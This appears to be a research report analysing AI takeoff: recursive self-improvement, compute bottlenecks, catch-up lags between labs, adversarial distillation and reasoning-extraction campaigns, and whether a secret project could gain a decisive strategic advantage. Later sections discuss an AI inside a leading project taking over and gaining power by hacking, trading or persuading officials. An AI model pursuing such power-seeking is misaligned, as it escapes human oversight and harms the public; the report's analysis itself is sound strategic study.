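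Suppose AI does all the research, so that doubling software efficiency also doubles the research done each month. The next doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last, but the project now supplies that effort twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) ÷ 2

times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next ones take as follows.

| r | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling |
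|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 9.5 months | 8.5 months |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

Progress speeds up only if r is above 1. Researchers at Forethought have used a range for r of 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of about 1.2, so r could easily be above or below 1.

In practice, AI does only part of the research, and doubling software efficiency does not double research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a condition for self-sustaining acceleration that allows for this:

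r × g × 6.5 > 1

Here g is the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point, and 6.5 is the estimated number of ECI points a project gains when its software becomes about 2.7 times as efficient. If r is 1, each point has to add about 15% to research effort. Reported productivity gains suggest each point adds about 9%, in which case r would have to be above 1.7.

Jaffe and Sherburn argue that this estimate leaves out taste, the ability to choose better experiments, which makes the same chips more productive. In their test, the compute multiplier from taste doubled with every 4.6 ECI points, so each point was equivalent to about 15% more experimental computing power. When they include this effect, they find that the loop could sustain itself under most of the plausible assumptions about returns, if AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If a third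 of the money still goes to people, the loop cannot sustain itself once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that gains on small tasks with clear scores carry over to frontier research.

### Experiments need computing power

AI researchers can propose far more experiments than a project has chips to run. The effect of this depends on how easily research labour can stand in for computing power, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Tadepalli's formula for research progress takes σ to be 1. For other values, with computing power fixed and labour multiplied by L,

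speed of progress = (0.55 × L^ρ + 0.45)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

| σ | Speed with 10 times the labour | Speed with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 12.6 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 35.4 |

If σ is 0.5, progress can become at most about 2.2 times as fast, however many AI researchers the project adds. That is less than the 2.33 times a sealed leader needs even against a rival without AI. If σ is 2, ten times the labour would make progress almost 5 times as fast.

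Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ using data on leading AI companies. In one version of their model, labour replaces computing power easily, but in a version that allows for the growing size of frontier experiments, it hardly does. The second version seems closer to the problem a leading lab faces, since some methods work only at large scale, though a lab can also learn a good deal from small experiments.

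Anthropic has been fairly pessimistic about this bottleneck. It estimated that doubling its overall progress would take about ten times the productivity gain it was then seeing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* replies that making researchers' work about five times faster would probably be enough. Tadepalli's formula gives a doubling with about 3.5 times the labour, which is closer to Redwood's guess.

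Better research taste eases the compute bottleneck more directly than extra labour does. If Opus 5.5's 2.3-fold advantage over the best experts carried over to a whole lab, it would be like having 2.3 times as many chips for experiments. That alone would make progress about 1.5 times as fast, according to Tadepalli's formula.

### Thousands of copies of one model

A project can run thousands of copies of its best model, but the copies all learned from the same data and tend to make the same choices. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 language models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers compared time to a river, and many of the rest to a weaver.

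Such sameness limits how much a project gains by asking more copies. Suppose it asks n copies how promising an idea is and averages their answers. If c is the correlation between any two copies' errors, the average is only as reliable as that of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × c)

independent judges. With c at 0.1, a thousand copies are worth about ten independent judges, and a million copies are worth hardly any more.

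Shared blind spots weaken checking in the same way. If ten independent reviewers each miss 10% of errors, only one error in ten billion gets past all of them. If the reviewers are copies that share a blind spot covering 5% of errors, at least 5% get through no matter how many copies check. This problem appeared in the self-play experiments described earlier, when majority votes marked wrong answers as correct.

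Rivals have this weakness too, because models from different companies resemble one another. In Jiang and colleagues' study, models from different developers often gave similar answers, and in Kirgis and colleagues' study, an OpenAI model repeated most of an Anthropic model's mistakes. But rivals can also read the work of thousands of people with different habits, whereas a sealed project has only its own staff. This difference may shrink if similar models come to do most of the outside research as well, because a sealed project would then miss less variety.

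There is little direct evidence on how to make AI researchers more varied, but methods like those that diversified synthetic training questions might help. For example, a project could give each group of copies different papers to start from and bar it from approaches that other groups had tried. The project could also download other developers' open-weight models before it isolated itself and use them as critics, though they would soon fall behind its own models. Training several leading models on different data would probably produce more variety, but it would use computing power that the project needs for experiments.

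The project's human researchers are the best remaining source of independent judgement. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the strongest human experts measured how much results varied by chance and ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. A sealed project would do well to keep its researchers in charge of deciding which improvements to accept, even though waiting for them would slow the models down.

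## How quickly do rivals catch up with a leader that keeps its work secret?

Rivals now match a leading model's test scores about three to ten months after its release, depending on the test. The leading developers in these comparisons keep their training methods secret but sell access to their models. A project that also withheld its models would probably stay ahead for longer, because rivals could not train on the models' answers. But its staff could still reveal its methods, spies could steal its work, and rivals could make the same discoveries themselves.

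### How far behind the followers are

Most measurements compare closed models with open-weight ones. Epoch AI found that open models lagged by an average of three months, or about 7 ECI points, from January 2023 to October 2025. The four-month lag mentioned earlier covers January to May 2026. Epoch AI calculated that figure by taking the best open model available on each day and finding the last day when the leading closed model was not clearly better.

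Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open model's lag from the first day a public closed model scored as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 led by then with 368.

The two methods can produce very different estimates of the lag. Suppose the leader releases one model on 1 January and a better one on 1 April, and an open model that matches the first one appears on 1 May. The open model is four months behind by Raschka's method and one month behind by Epoch AI's.

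The lag also depends on when someone measures it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and fell another day behind every day after that. A follower that releases a model every four months, and is two months behind at each release, is four months behind on average.

The choice of test makes a bigger difference to the measured lag. Open models reach a given score four to six months after closed ones on benchmarks with public questions, and eight to ten months after on benchmarks with private questions. These ranges come from comparing when the first closed model and the first open model passed each score threshold on 17 benchmarks. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 passed the same ones 4.3 months later.

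Developers can train on public test questions or very similar tasks, so the figures from private tests are probably closer to the real lag. Those figures may be slightly too high, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes perform worse.

Estimates for a single model can disagree just as much. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, was 95 days behind by Raschka's count. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, scored it above Claude Fable 5 on a set of agent tasks, although they still prefer Fable for their own work. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes British and American government tests of K3's hacking ability. K3 scored 32.2%, while the top US models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals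 in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

Researchers also disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues divide recent history into eras, each beginning when a closed lab introduced a new kind of model. Open models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the first reliable agent. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, sees a steady lag of about six months. The threshold method suggests that the lag was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since. These findings are compatible because open models can match the first model of each new era sooner while remaining just as far behind the current leader.

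A leader's nearest rival is usually another closed company, so the gap between the leader and the best open model overstates the leader's advantage. In Epoch AI's data to May 2026, the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were within about 3 points of one another, while the best open model was almost 8 points behind OpenAI's.

On the other hand, none of these measurements can include unreleased models. By Cloutier and colleagues' account, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They estimate a delay of up to 114 days between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos and the release of Claude Fable 5. The lag between what two companies have actually built is

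real lag = measured lag + leader's release delay − follower's release delay

If the measured lag is 93 days and the leader waits 114 days while the follower waits 30, the real lag is 177 days, or almost six months.

### Papers, job changes and conversation

When a company publishes a method, every rival can read it the same day, but using it takes longer because a rival has to test the method and then train a new model. Epoch AI assumes the training run alone takes about three months. A leader can prevent rivals from learning its own methods this way by not publishing them.

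In other industries, published ideas have spread much more slowly. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* uses citations to measure the delay, and finds that science most often takes 3.3 years to pass from one firm to another, and technology 4.8 years. These figures probably overstate the delay, because a firm may use an idea long before citing it.

Secrecy is less effective when employees talk to people at rival firms. In *The Sources of Innovation*, von Hippel (1988) explains that engineers at competing firms help one another because much of the know-how they need is too specialised for anyone to publish, and working it out again is slow and expensive. They ask the people most likely to have it, who often work for a rival. Lambert describes the same habit in Silicon Valley, where people accept that AI researchers chat with friends after work about the latest technical secrets. These conversations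 can pass on details that papers usually leave out, such as which experiments failed.

Researchers who change jobs also bring ideas to the leader. Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. Most Chinese AI researchers who move to American institutions stay there. Job changes may therefore bring the richest companies more knowledge than they lose. An isolated project would give up that benefit, and to stop leaks it would have to keep its staff from changing jobs or discussing their work with friends.

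In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published estimates of how quickly such information leaks, based on data from 100 American firms. Rivals generally learned within 12 to 18 months that a firm had decided to develop a new product or process, and within about a year how it worked. In the simple model above, an average delay of a year would limit a one-way closed leader to a lead of about six weeks, compared with one month at the model's assumed leak rate.

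AI secrets may leak faster than that. A training method can be simple enough to explain in a conversation, whereas a chemical process may depend on equipment that a rival doesn't have. But if a secret takes a year to reach rivals, the leader may have replaced the method by then.

### Knowing that something is possible

A rival can learn a lot from a result even if it learns nothing about the method. Before a breakthrough, a company has to decide whether an uncertain idea deserves its best people and a large share of its chips. Once a competitor succeeds, the company knows that some version of the idea works. Epoch AI compares this to running a mile in under four minutes, which other runners soon did after the first one managed it.

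The clearest example in AI is OpenAI's o1. OpenAI kept most of its method secret, but rivals followed within months. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 after training it with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of Epoch AI's speculative guess for o1. Epoch AI also reports a rumour that Anthropic had reproduced the basic idea within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. Even if that is true, Anthropic may have needed much longer to get the full benefit, as nostalgebraist suggests.

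But o1 was not a complete surprise. According to Cloutier and colleagues, every major lab was already publishing research on giving models more time to think by mid-2024. Some of them would probably have built reasoning models soon without OpenAI's example, so the quick reproduction of o1 doesn't show how long a truly unexpected idea would stay exclusive.

AlphaFold 2 is a better test, because the group that reproduced it was small and had little information about how it worked. DeepMind's program predicts the shape of a protein from its chemical sequence, and in late 2020 it won a scientific contest by a wide margin. DeepMind described the general design but withheld the exact architecture and training details. Within seven months, an academic team had built RoseTTAFold, which scored 80.3% on the contest's proteins, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90.2%. Epoch AI estimates that the team used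 about half as much computing power as DeepMind.

So withholding the details kept DeepMind ahead for at least seven months. DeepMind then published its method on the same day RoseTTAFold appeared, so nobody knows how long the academics would have needed to close the remaining gap.

To close this channel, a leader has to hide its results as well as its methods. That rules out selling the model and may rule out using it in ways outsiders would notice. A sealed project could hide a breakthrough for as long as it used the breakthrough only for its own research.

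### How much distillation saves

Distillation transfers abilities without the method that produced them. Developers often distil their own large model, the teacher, into a smaller, cheaper student. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, calls the practice adversarial when a rival does it without permission.

In the original form of distillation, the student learns the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next token. Customers normally see only the finished text, which carries less information per token but still works well as training material. A rival can also use the teacher to grade the student's answers or to write tasks for reinforcement learning.

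DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them at a time. DeepSeek distilled it into several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with about 800,000 written examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI compares their scores on two mathematics tests (AIME and MATH) and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
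| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Largest student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Second student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Third student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Smallest student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student reached 87% to 97% of R1's scores. The smallest did well on MATH but reached only about a third of R1's AIME score, and its GPQA score was not far above the 25% expected from guessing. A rival therefore needs a fairly large model to match most of a strong teacher's performance.

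The saving in computing power also varies by test. To reach the same score, a distilled model needed several times less pretraining computation on GPQA and at least hundreds of times less on MATH. The MATH result is weak evidence of general ability, because distilling one narrow skill takes much less computation than distilling a broad range of them.

There is less evidence about broad ability. Olmo 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. People who compared answers from GPT-5 and the much smaller GPT-5 mini preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time, but small models are noticeably worse at recalling facts. Epoch AI concludes that distillation probably makes a rival several times more efficient, but not ten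 times.

Lambert expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning becomes a larger part of training, because a model then learns mainly from its own attempts. A rival still has to build the environments and pay for the training. But distillation can make that training more productive, because a student model that has imitated a strong teacher will solve more tasks from the start.

### The disputes over distillation

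American officials began accusing Chinese companies of distillation when DeepSeek released R1. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, as Just Security reports.

A year later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It later made a larger accusation against operators linked to Alibaba, covering 22 April to 5 June 2026, which is reported in Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. Epoch AI's rough figure of 10,000 tokens per exchange gives the following totals.

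| Company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 billion |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 288 billion |

DeepSeek's total is less than half the amount it used to distil R1 into the Qwen models. The other three totals are many times larger than that. Even Alibaba's total is only about 1% of a leading pretraining dataset, but that would be a very large amount for the later stages of training.

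Anthropic says MiniMax's campaign moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. A rival can therefore start learning from a new model almost at once, and how long it takes to catch up depends mostly on its own training.

These numbers come from Anthropic, which is making the accusation. It cites internet addresses, account data and confirmation from other companies, but outsiders can't check most of this evidence. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since it uses the same announcement to argue for restricting chip exports to China. China's Ministry of Commerce responded to American allegations in September 2026 by saying that they had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

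The ministry was responding to a much stronger claim. In a joint advisory, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) call distillation the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy and allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 only about six weeks before the British and American governments published their test of K3, so Moonshot would have had to add the data late in training.

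At least one part of the advisory can't be right as written. It says that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, and Anthropic didn't release Sonnet 4.5 until that September. The agencies may have good evidence that they can't publish, but this mistake is a reason to be cautious about the details.

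OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt, which began in early July 2026, to extract a model's protected reasoning. This is the working that the model produces before its answer and that OpenAI keeps from users. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and had counted 15,000 suspicious users by the time it stopped the campaign on 28 July. OpenAI blamed people working for Moonshot for a central part of the activity but published no technical evidence.

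Sixteen thousand prompts is far fewer than the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to train its own student models. But full reasoning can be more useful than answers alone, because it shows the student model how to reach an answer.

In November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* set out its defences. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning succeeded on average 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026). This is a large improvement against the attacks OpenAI tested. Protecting the reasoning doesn't stop a rival from training on the answers, which customers pay to see. OpenAI also bans thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week for distillation, according to an automated summary, DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026).

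It is unclear how much of China's progress these campaigns explain. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from the American think tank SCSP, puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at about 26 ECI points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. SCSP accepts that benchmark scores can't show how much of this progress came from distillation and how much from Chinese companies' own engineering. The gap was at its narrowest more than a year before the alleged Alibaba campaign, the largest known. Earlier campaigns may have gone unnoticed, but the timing suggests that distillation isn't the main reason Chinese models are close behind.

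A leader can prevent rivals from distilling a model by not letting them query it. It would lose the income from that model, or most of it if it sold access only to a few trusted customers. Rivals could still distil its older public models, hire its staff, steal its work or find the same methods on their own.

### Theft and the Soviet bomb

CNAS (2026), an American think tank, lists industrial espionage alongside distillation and better access to chips as ways for rivals to close the gap. A thief could take research notes and code, or the parameters of the finished model. A rival with stolen parameters would have the whole model without having to train it, although the leader would pull ahead again when it built a better one. Keeping quiet about its work doesn't protect a project from theft, but good security can, and a sealed project with no public users would have fewer points of access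 to secure.

Kokotajlo uses the Soviet atomic bomb as an example of a lead that lasted despite spying. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the American bomb, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium design in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb followed that design closely.

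The Soviet Union had the bomb design for about three years before it could begin making plutonium in quantity, when it started its first production reactor in June 1948. It tested a bomb about a year later. An AI company that already had enough chips would not face that delay.

### Computing power against copying

Many companies behind the leaders lack chips. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and argues that copying probably can't make up for a tenfold gap. Leaders can also copy followers, so the spread of ideas gives followers little advantage. Followers also need months to test and apply an idea, while the leader keeps improving. Distillation does favour followers, but it probably reduces the computing they need by less than a factor of ten.

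This argument explains why followers don't overtake the leader, but a tenfold gap can still amount to a lead of only a few months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that leading models gained 0.55 units of capability a year, and that one unit takes e^(1/0.168) times as much computation. Better methods and more chips together were therefore worth e^(0.55/0.168), or about 26 times as much computation each year. If a leader is ahead by a factor of G, after counting both chips and methods, its lead in months is

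lead = 12 × ln(G) ÷ ln(26)

Suppose a rival has a tenth of the leader's computing power and distillation makes it three times as efficient.

| What still reaches the rival | Leader's advantage, G | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| The leader's methods and its models' answers | 3.3 | 4.4 months |
| The leader's methods only | 10 | 8.5 months |
| Neither, after one year | 20 | 11.0 months |

The last row assumes that the leader and its rival start with equally efficient methods, and that the leader's methods then become six times as efficient each year while the rival's become three times as efficient.

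The first row is close to the four months that Epoch AI measured, but this is partly luck. Estimates from different Llama generations vary, so a tenfold advantage could be worth anywhere from 5 to 11 months. Still, the calculation suggests that a leader might double its lead over rivals with far fewer chips by withholding its models, and that keeping its methods secret would matter more the longer the secrecy lasted. Against a rival with as many chips, the leader would start without that advantage and depend on its methods alone.

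Lambert expected the leading American companies to be further ahead, given how much more they spend, and suggests that performance may rise only with the logarithm of computing power. The formula above is based on the same assumption, so each tenfold increase in spending produces the same gain.

Computing power can be an unreliable guide to which project has the best model. By Epoch AI's estimates, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with less than a tenth of the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-5, and the model came within 2 ECI points of GPT-5 five months after its release. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about eight times as much computation as GPT-5 but scored lower, so a project can have the most chips and still not lead. These estimates are rough and leave out the computing power used for experiments.

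Epoch AI thinks the gap in computing power may widen over the next few years, as American companies build enormous data centres and export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy. Followers might make up some of the difference by renting or smuggling chips. A leader with more chips could also use them to run more AI systems that do research, which could widen its lead even if the gap in computing power stayed the same.

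## Could one closed project take off alone?

A closed project could take off alone (go from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it) if the whole takeoff fit within the few months that now separate it from its rivals, or if its AI sped up its research far more than its rivals' AI sped up theirs. A company that keeps its best models private but still has customers is better placed to do this than a sealed project, which gives up data and income that could help its lead grow.

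### How large a lead would be decisive

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) quotes Bostrom's test for a decisive strategic advantage, which is whether the advantage would allow "complete world domination". A project can meet this test without using its advantage. Kokotajlo thought people who held such an advantage might not use it, or might use it only to help enforce a ban on unauthorised AI projects. He worried more that an AI inside the leading project might take over.

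Bostrom's argument, described earlier, works only if the takeoff is shorter than the gap between the first project and the second. In past technology races, that gap ranged from weeks to years. The Soviet Union was four years behind the United States with the atomic bomb and three years behind with the two-stage hydrogen bomb. But in 1961 the first American flew into space 23 days after the Soviet Union's Yuri Gagarin, and an American reached orbit within a year. In both weapons races, a two-year takeoff would have ended before the second country caught up, but in the space race it would not have. The leading AI projects are months apart, so the argument now works only for a takeoff that lasts weeks or months.

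Kokotajlo instead asked how far ahead a country would have had to be in the past. He borrowed the Elo system, which chess players use to compare strength. If one side's rating is d points higher, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 400 Elo points gives a 91% chance of winning. Kokotajlo estimated that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state would have rated at least 400 points above the entire world of 30 years earlier. For example, he thought the Germany of 1939 could have beaten the whole world of 1910. He also noted that a single ship of a new type could sometimes defeat a whole fleet of the old type.

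If a 30-year lead was enough then, and change becomes 10 to 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, the same advantage takes only

30 years ÷ 10 = 3 years, or 30 years ÷ 100 = 0.3 years

The conversion also works in the other direction.

| Lead over the nearest rival | Worth at 10 times the speed | Worth at 100 times the speed | Speed at which it equals 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.5 years | 25 years | 120 times |
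| 6 months | 5 years | 50 years | 60 times |
| 1 year | 10 years | 100 years | 30 times |
| 3 years | 30 years | 300 years | 10 times |

Kokotajlo's story ends with a leader six months ahead, which he equates with 15 to 150 years in the Industrial Revolution. That requires change 30 to 300 times as fast, but he assumed 10 to 100 times. At those speeds, six months corresponds to 5 to 50 years, so the lead reaches the 30-year mark only in the faster part of his range.

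To take off alone, a project would need to keep today's lead of a few months until progress was around 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution. As the hoarding model showed, a speed-up that everyone shares shrinks a lead measured in months, so the lead would probably be shorter by then.

### A company far ahead is not a country far ahead

Germany in 1939 had tens of millions of people, a large army and the factories to supply it, and nearly all of its technology was decades ahead of 1910. An AI company that is far ahead has better software but no army, and its data centres stand at known addresses and need a lot of electricity. Its own government could shut it down with a few hundred police officers, at least until the company had turned its software into some other kind of power.

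That conversion may be slow. Kokotajlo's calculation assumes that AI speeds up everything equally, but construction may speed up less than research. Suppose that AI makes research 100 times as fast but only doubles the speed of factory construction. A six-month lead would then give the project time for 50 years of research at the old pace but only one year of construction, so it could have built few of its new designs.

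A project could gain some kinds of power with little construction, for example by breaking into other people's computers, making money on financial markets, or persuading officials to trust it. Better designs could also shorten construction. These possibilities weaken the objection, but they don't justify the comparison with Germany, because nobody knows whether a lead in software alone could defeat states with nuclear weapons.

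A company could overcome much of this by working with its government, with the company supplying the AI and the country supplying the army, factories and legal protection. Its lead over the best project in a rival country would then matter most, and that lead may be longer than its lead over a competitor in the same city.

### When leads grow and when they shrink

In February 2026, Sytsma, an economist at the American research organisation RAND, published a model of how a lead in AI could become permanent economic dominance. Sytsma defines a "decisive economic advantage" as one where the leader's gains lead to further gains until a follower can no longer restore the balance. The term refers to wealth, and such an advantage doesn't necessarily bring military control.

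The model compares two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them.

- The technology gap, x, measures how much better the leader's AI is.
- The deployment gap, z, measures how much more the leader's economy uses AI.
- The hardware gap, h, measures how much more computing capacity the leader has.
- The income gap, y, depends on x and z, and on how much other capital each side owns.

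Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio. Zero means that the two sides are equal, and 0.7 means that the leader has about twice as much. Once the initial head start has faded, and as long as the leader has enough hardware, the gaps change each year by

change in x = λ_x × x + β × z

change in z = ρ × x + λ_z × z

change in h = μ × y + λ_h × h

The λ terms are the rates at which each gap would grow or shrink by itself. They are usually negative, because followers imitate the leader and catch up. With λ_x at −0.14, for example, half of the technology gap disappears in five years. The other terms describe how one gap widens another. Using AI produces data that improves it (β), better AI gets more use (ρ), and higher income pays for more hardware (μ).

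If λ_x and λ_z are both negative, the lead shrinks when

λ_x × λ_z > β × ρ

and grows when the right-hand side is larger. In a case that Sytsma calls a scaling wall, both λs are −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The left side is 0.0625 and the right side 0.005, so the lead shrinks. In a case called the development flywheel, both λs are −0.2, and β and ρ are both 0.9. Now the left side is 0.04 and the right side 0.81, so the lead grows even though followers copy the technology quickly.

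Income matters more when the leader runs short of hardware, because it can't deploy more AI than its chips can run. The leader earns more, buys more chips, deploys more AI, learns from its use and earns more again. A chip shortage can therefore help the leader if it is rich enough to expand its chip supply faster than the follower.

A lead can also grow without data or income from customers if λ_x is positive, meaning that better AI speeds up AI research enough to outweigh imitation.

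Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen parameters. The lead tended to shrink in about a fifth of them. In about half (2,024), the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. Of those, 1,942 had a positive λ_x, 80 came from reinvested income, and 2 came from deployment data alone.

These counts are not real-world probabilities, because Sytsma drew λ_x evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which made it positive in about five draws out of eight before the simulation began. The upper limit of 0.50 also has a weak basis. Sytsma assumed that AI makes the leader's software progress four times as fast, that half of software progress affects the technology gap, and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up after imitation. This gives a gain of about 0.5 a year. But a research team that works four times as fast adds a steady amount to the gap each year, whereas a λ_x of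 0.5 makes the yearly addition grow with the gap.

Two of the results depend less on these choices. Varying the initial head start from 3 to 24 months made almost no difference to how often leads shrank, though longer head starts led to more extreme gaps. Even with a positive λ_x, the leader took about ten years on average to become 100 times richer, far longer than the takeoffs of weeks or months in which Bostrom's argument would apply today.

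### What isolation does to the feedbacks

Sytsma's model describes economies instead of companies and includes no isolated projects. Its equations can still show how secrecy might help or hurt. The numbers that follow are invented.

A one-way closed company that sells its models keeps both feedbacks and slows imitation. Suppose λ_x and λ_z are both −0.2. The lead then grows if the product of the two feedbacks, β × ρ, is above 0.04. If secrecy halves the speed at which rivals copy the technology, λ_x becomes −0.1 and β × ρ only has to be above 0.02.

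A sealed project has no outside users, so β is zero. The technology gap then follows

change in x = λ_x × x

If λ_x is negative, the lead shrinks. Halving the speed of imitation, from λ_x = −0.2 to −0.1, doubles the time the project takes to lose half its lead, from 3.5 years to 7, but can't make the lead grow. The project also has no sales to pay for hardware. Under Sytsma's range for λ_h, half of any hardware advantage would disappear in 2 to 7 years unless someone else paid to maintain it.

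The equation is still too kind to a sealed project, because the rival goes on reading outside research that the project can't see. If that research is worth r a year to the rival,

change in x = λ_x × x − r

The sealed project eventually falls behind if λ_x is negative. If λ_x is positive, its lead grows only if x is already larger than r ÷ λ_x when it closes. For example, if r is 0.05, the project's technology must be about 65% better than the rival's at that point when λ_x is 0.1, but only about 11% better when λ_x is 0.5.

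A sealed project needs AI that improves AI, and it needs a sufficient lead before it closes. A company with customers can build that lead while still open to outside data and research, which suggests that sealing makes more sense as a last stage than a first one.

### Three ways to take off in private

A private takeoff could happen in a company that sells only its weaker models, in a secret government project, or in a sealed project. Each of the three would need different things from outsiders.

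| | Company selling weaker models | Secret government project | Sealed project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside research | Reads whatever is public | Reads whatever is public and may spy | None after closing |
| New human data | Users and paid experts | Contractors and government records | Its own staff |
| Money | Customers and investors | Taxes | A state or very patient investors |
| Computing power | Its existing data centres | Takes over private data centres or builds its own | Buys from outside suppliers |
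| What could give it away | Staff, stolen models, surprising results | Missing researchers, new sites | Chip orders, electricity use |

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. The company uses its strongest models for its own research and later sells the public a smaller, cheaper one. Its progress speeds up, but China steals one of its models, and a Chinese project stays about two months behind. A whistleblower also leaks a memo to the press about the dangers of the company's newest system.

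The scenario is a story, not evidence that any of this will happen, but it shows how much a project might still draw from outside during a fast takeoff. OpenBrain has customers, investors, access to public research and the support of its government.

A company with a lead wouldn't have to give up much income to hide its best work. Customers compare its public model with what competitors sell, so it only needs to release something slightly better. If it is six months ahead, it could hold back each model for almost six months and still sell the best product on the market.

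The faster progress became, the less outsiders would know about a closed project's real abilities. At today's pace, a delay of 114 days, the upper estimate for Anthropic's Mythos, hides about 4 ECI points of progress. At ten times that pace, the same delay would hide about 44 points, more than the gap between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5.

Using AIs as researchers would also make secrets easier to keep in some ways. They can't take a job with a rival or talk to friends after work, and a company can record everything they write and delete what they remember. A small human staff could direct thousands of them, so fewer people would know all the secrets. But a rival could get the entire research workforce by stealing one model file.

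An employee who wanted to warn the public might have trouble convincing anyone. People have heard many exaggerated claims about AI, and a company can explain away a resignation. A convincing warning would probably need documents or records of what the AI had done. If the takeoff lasted only a few months, it might end before governments finished checking this evidence.

**A secret government project.** A government doesn't need customers, so it could remove the commercial limit on secrecy. It could also merge several companies' work. In one ending of *AI 2027*, the American government moves computing power from other companies to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI computing rises from 20% to 50%. By the earlier formula, 2.5 times as much computing power would add about three and a half months to its lead. Sharing the companies' secret methods might add a few more.

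A closed project large enough to take off alone would be hard to hide from other governments. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. Rivals could similarly notice if leading AI researchers stopped attending conferences and their companies withdrew products. Satellites can also photograph large data centres, although the pictures don't show whether the chips inside are serving customers or running AI systems that do research.

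A government might therefore find it easier to hide a project's progress than its existence. A rival that knew about the project but not its progress might assume it was far along and start its own.

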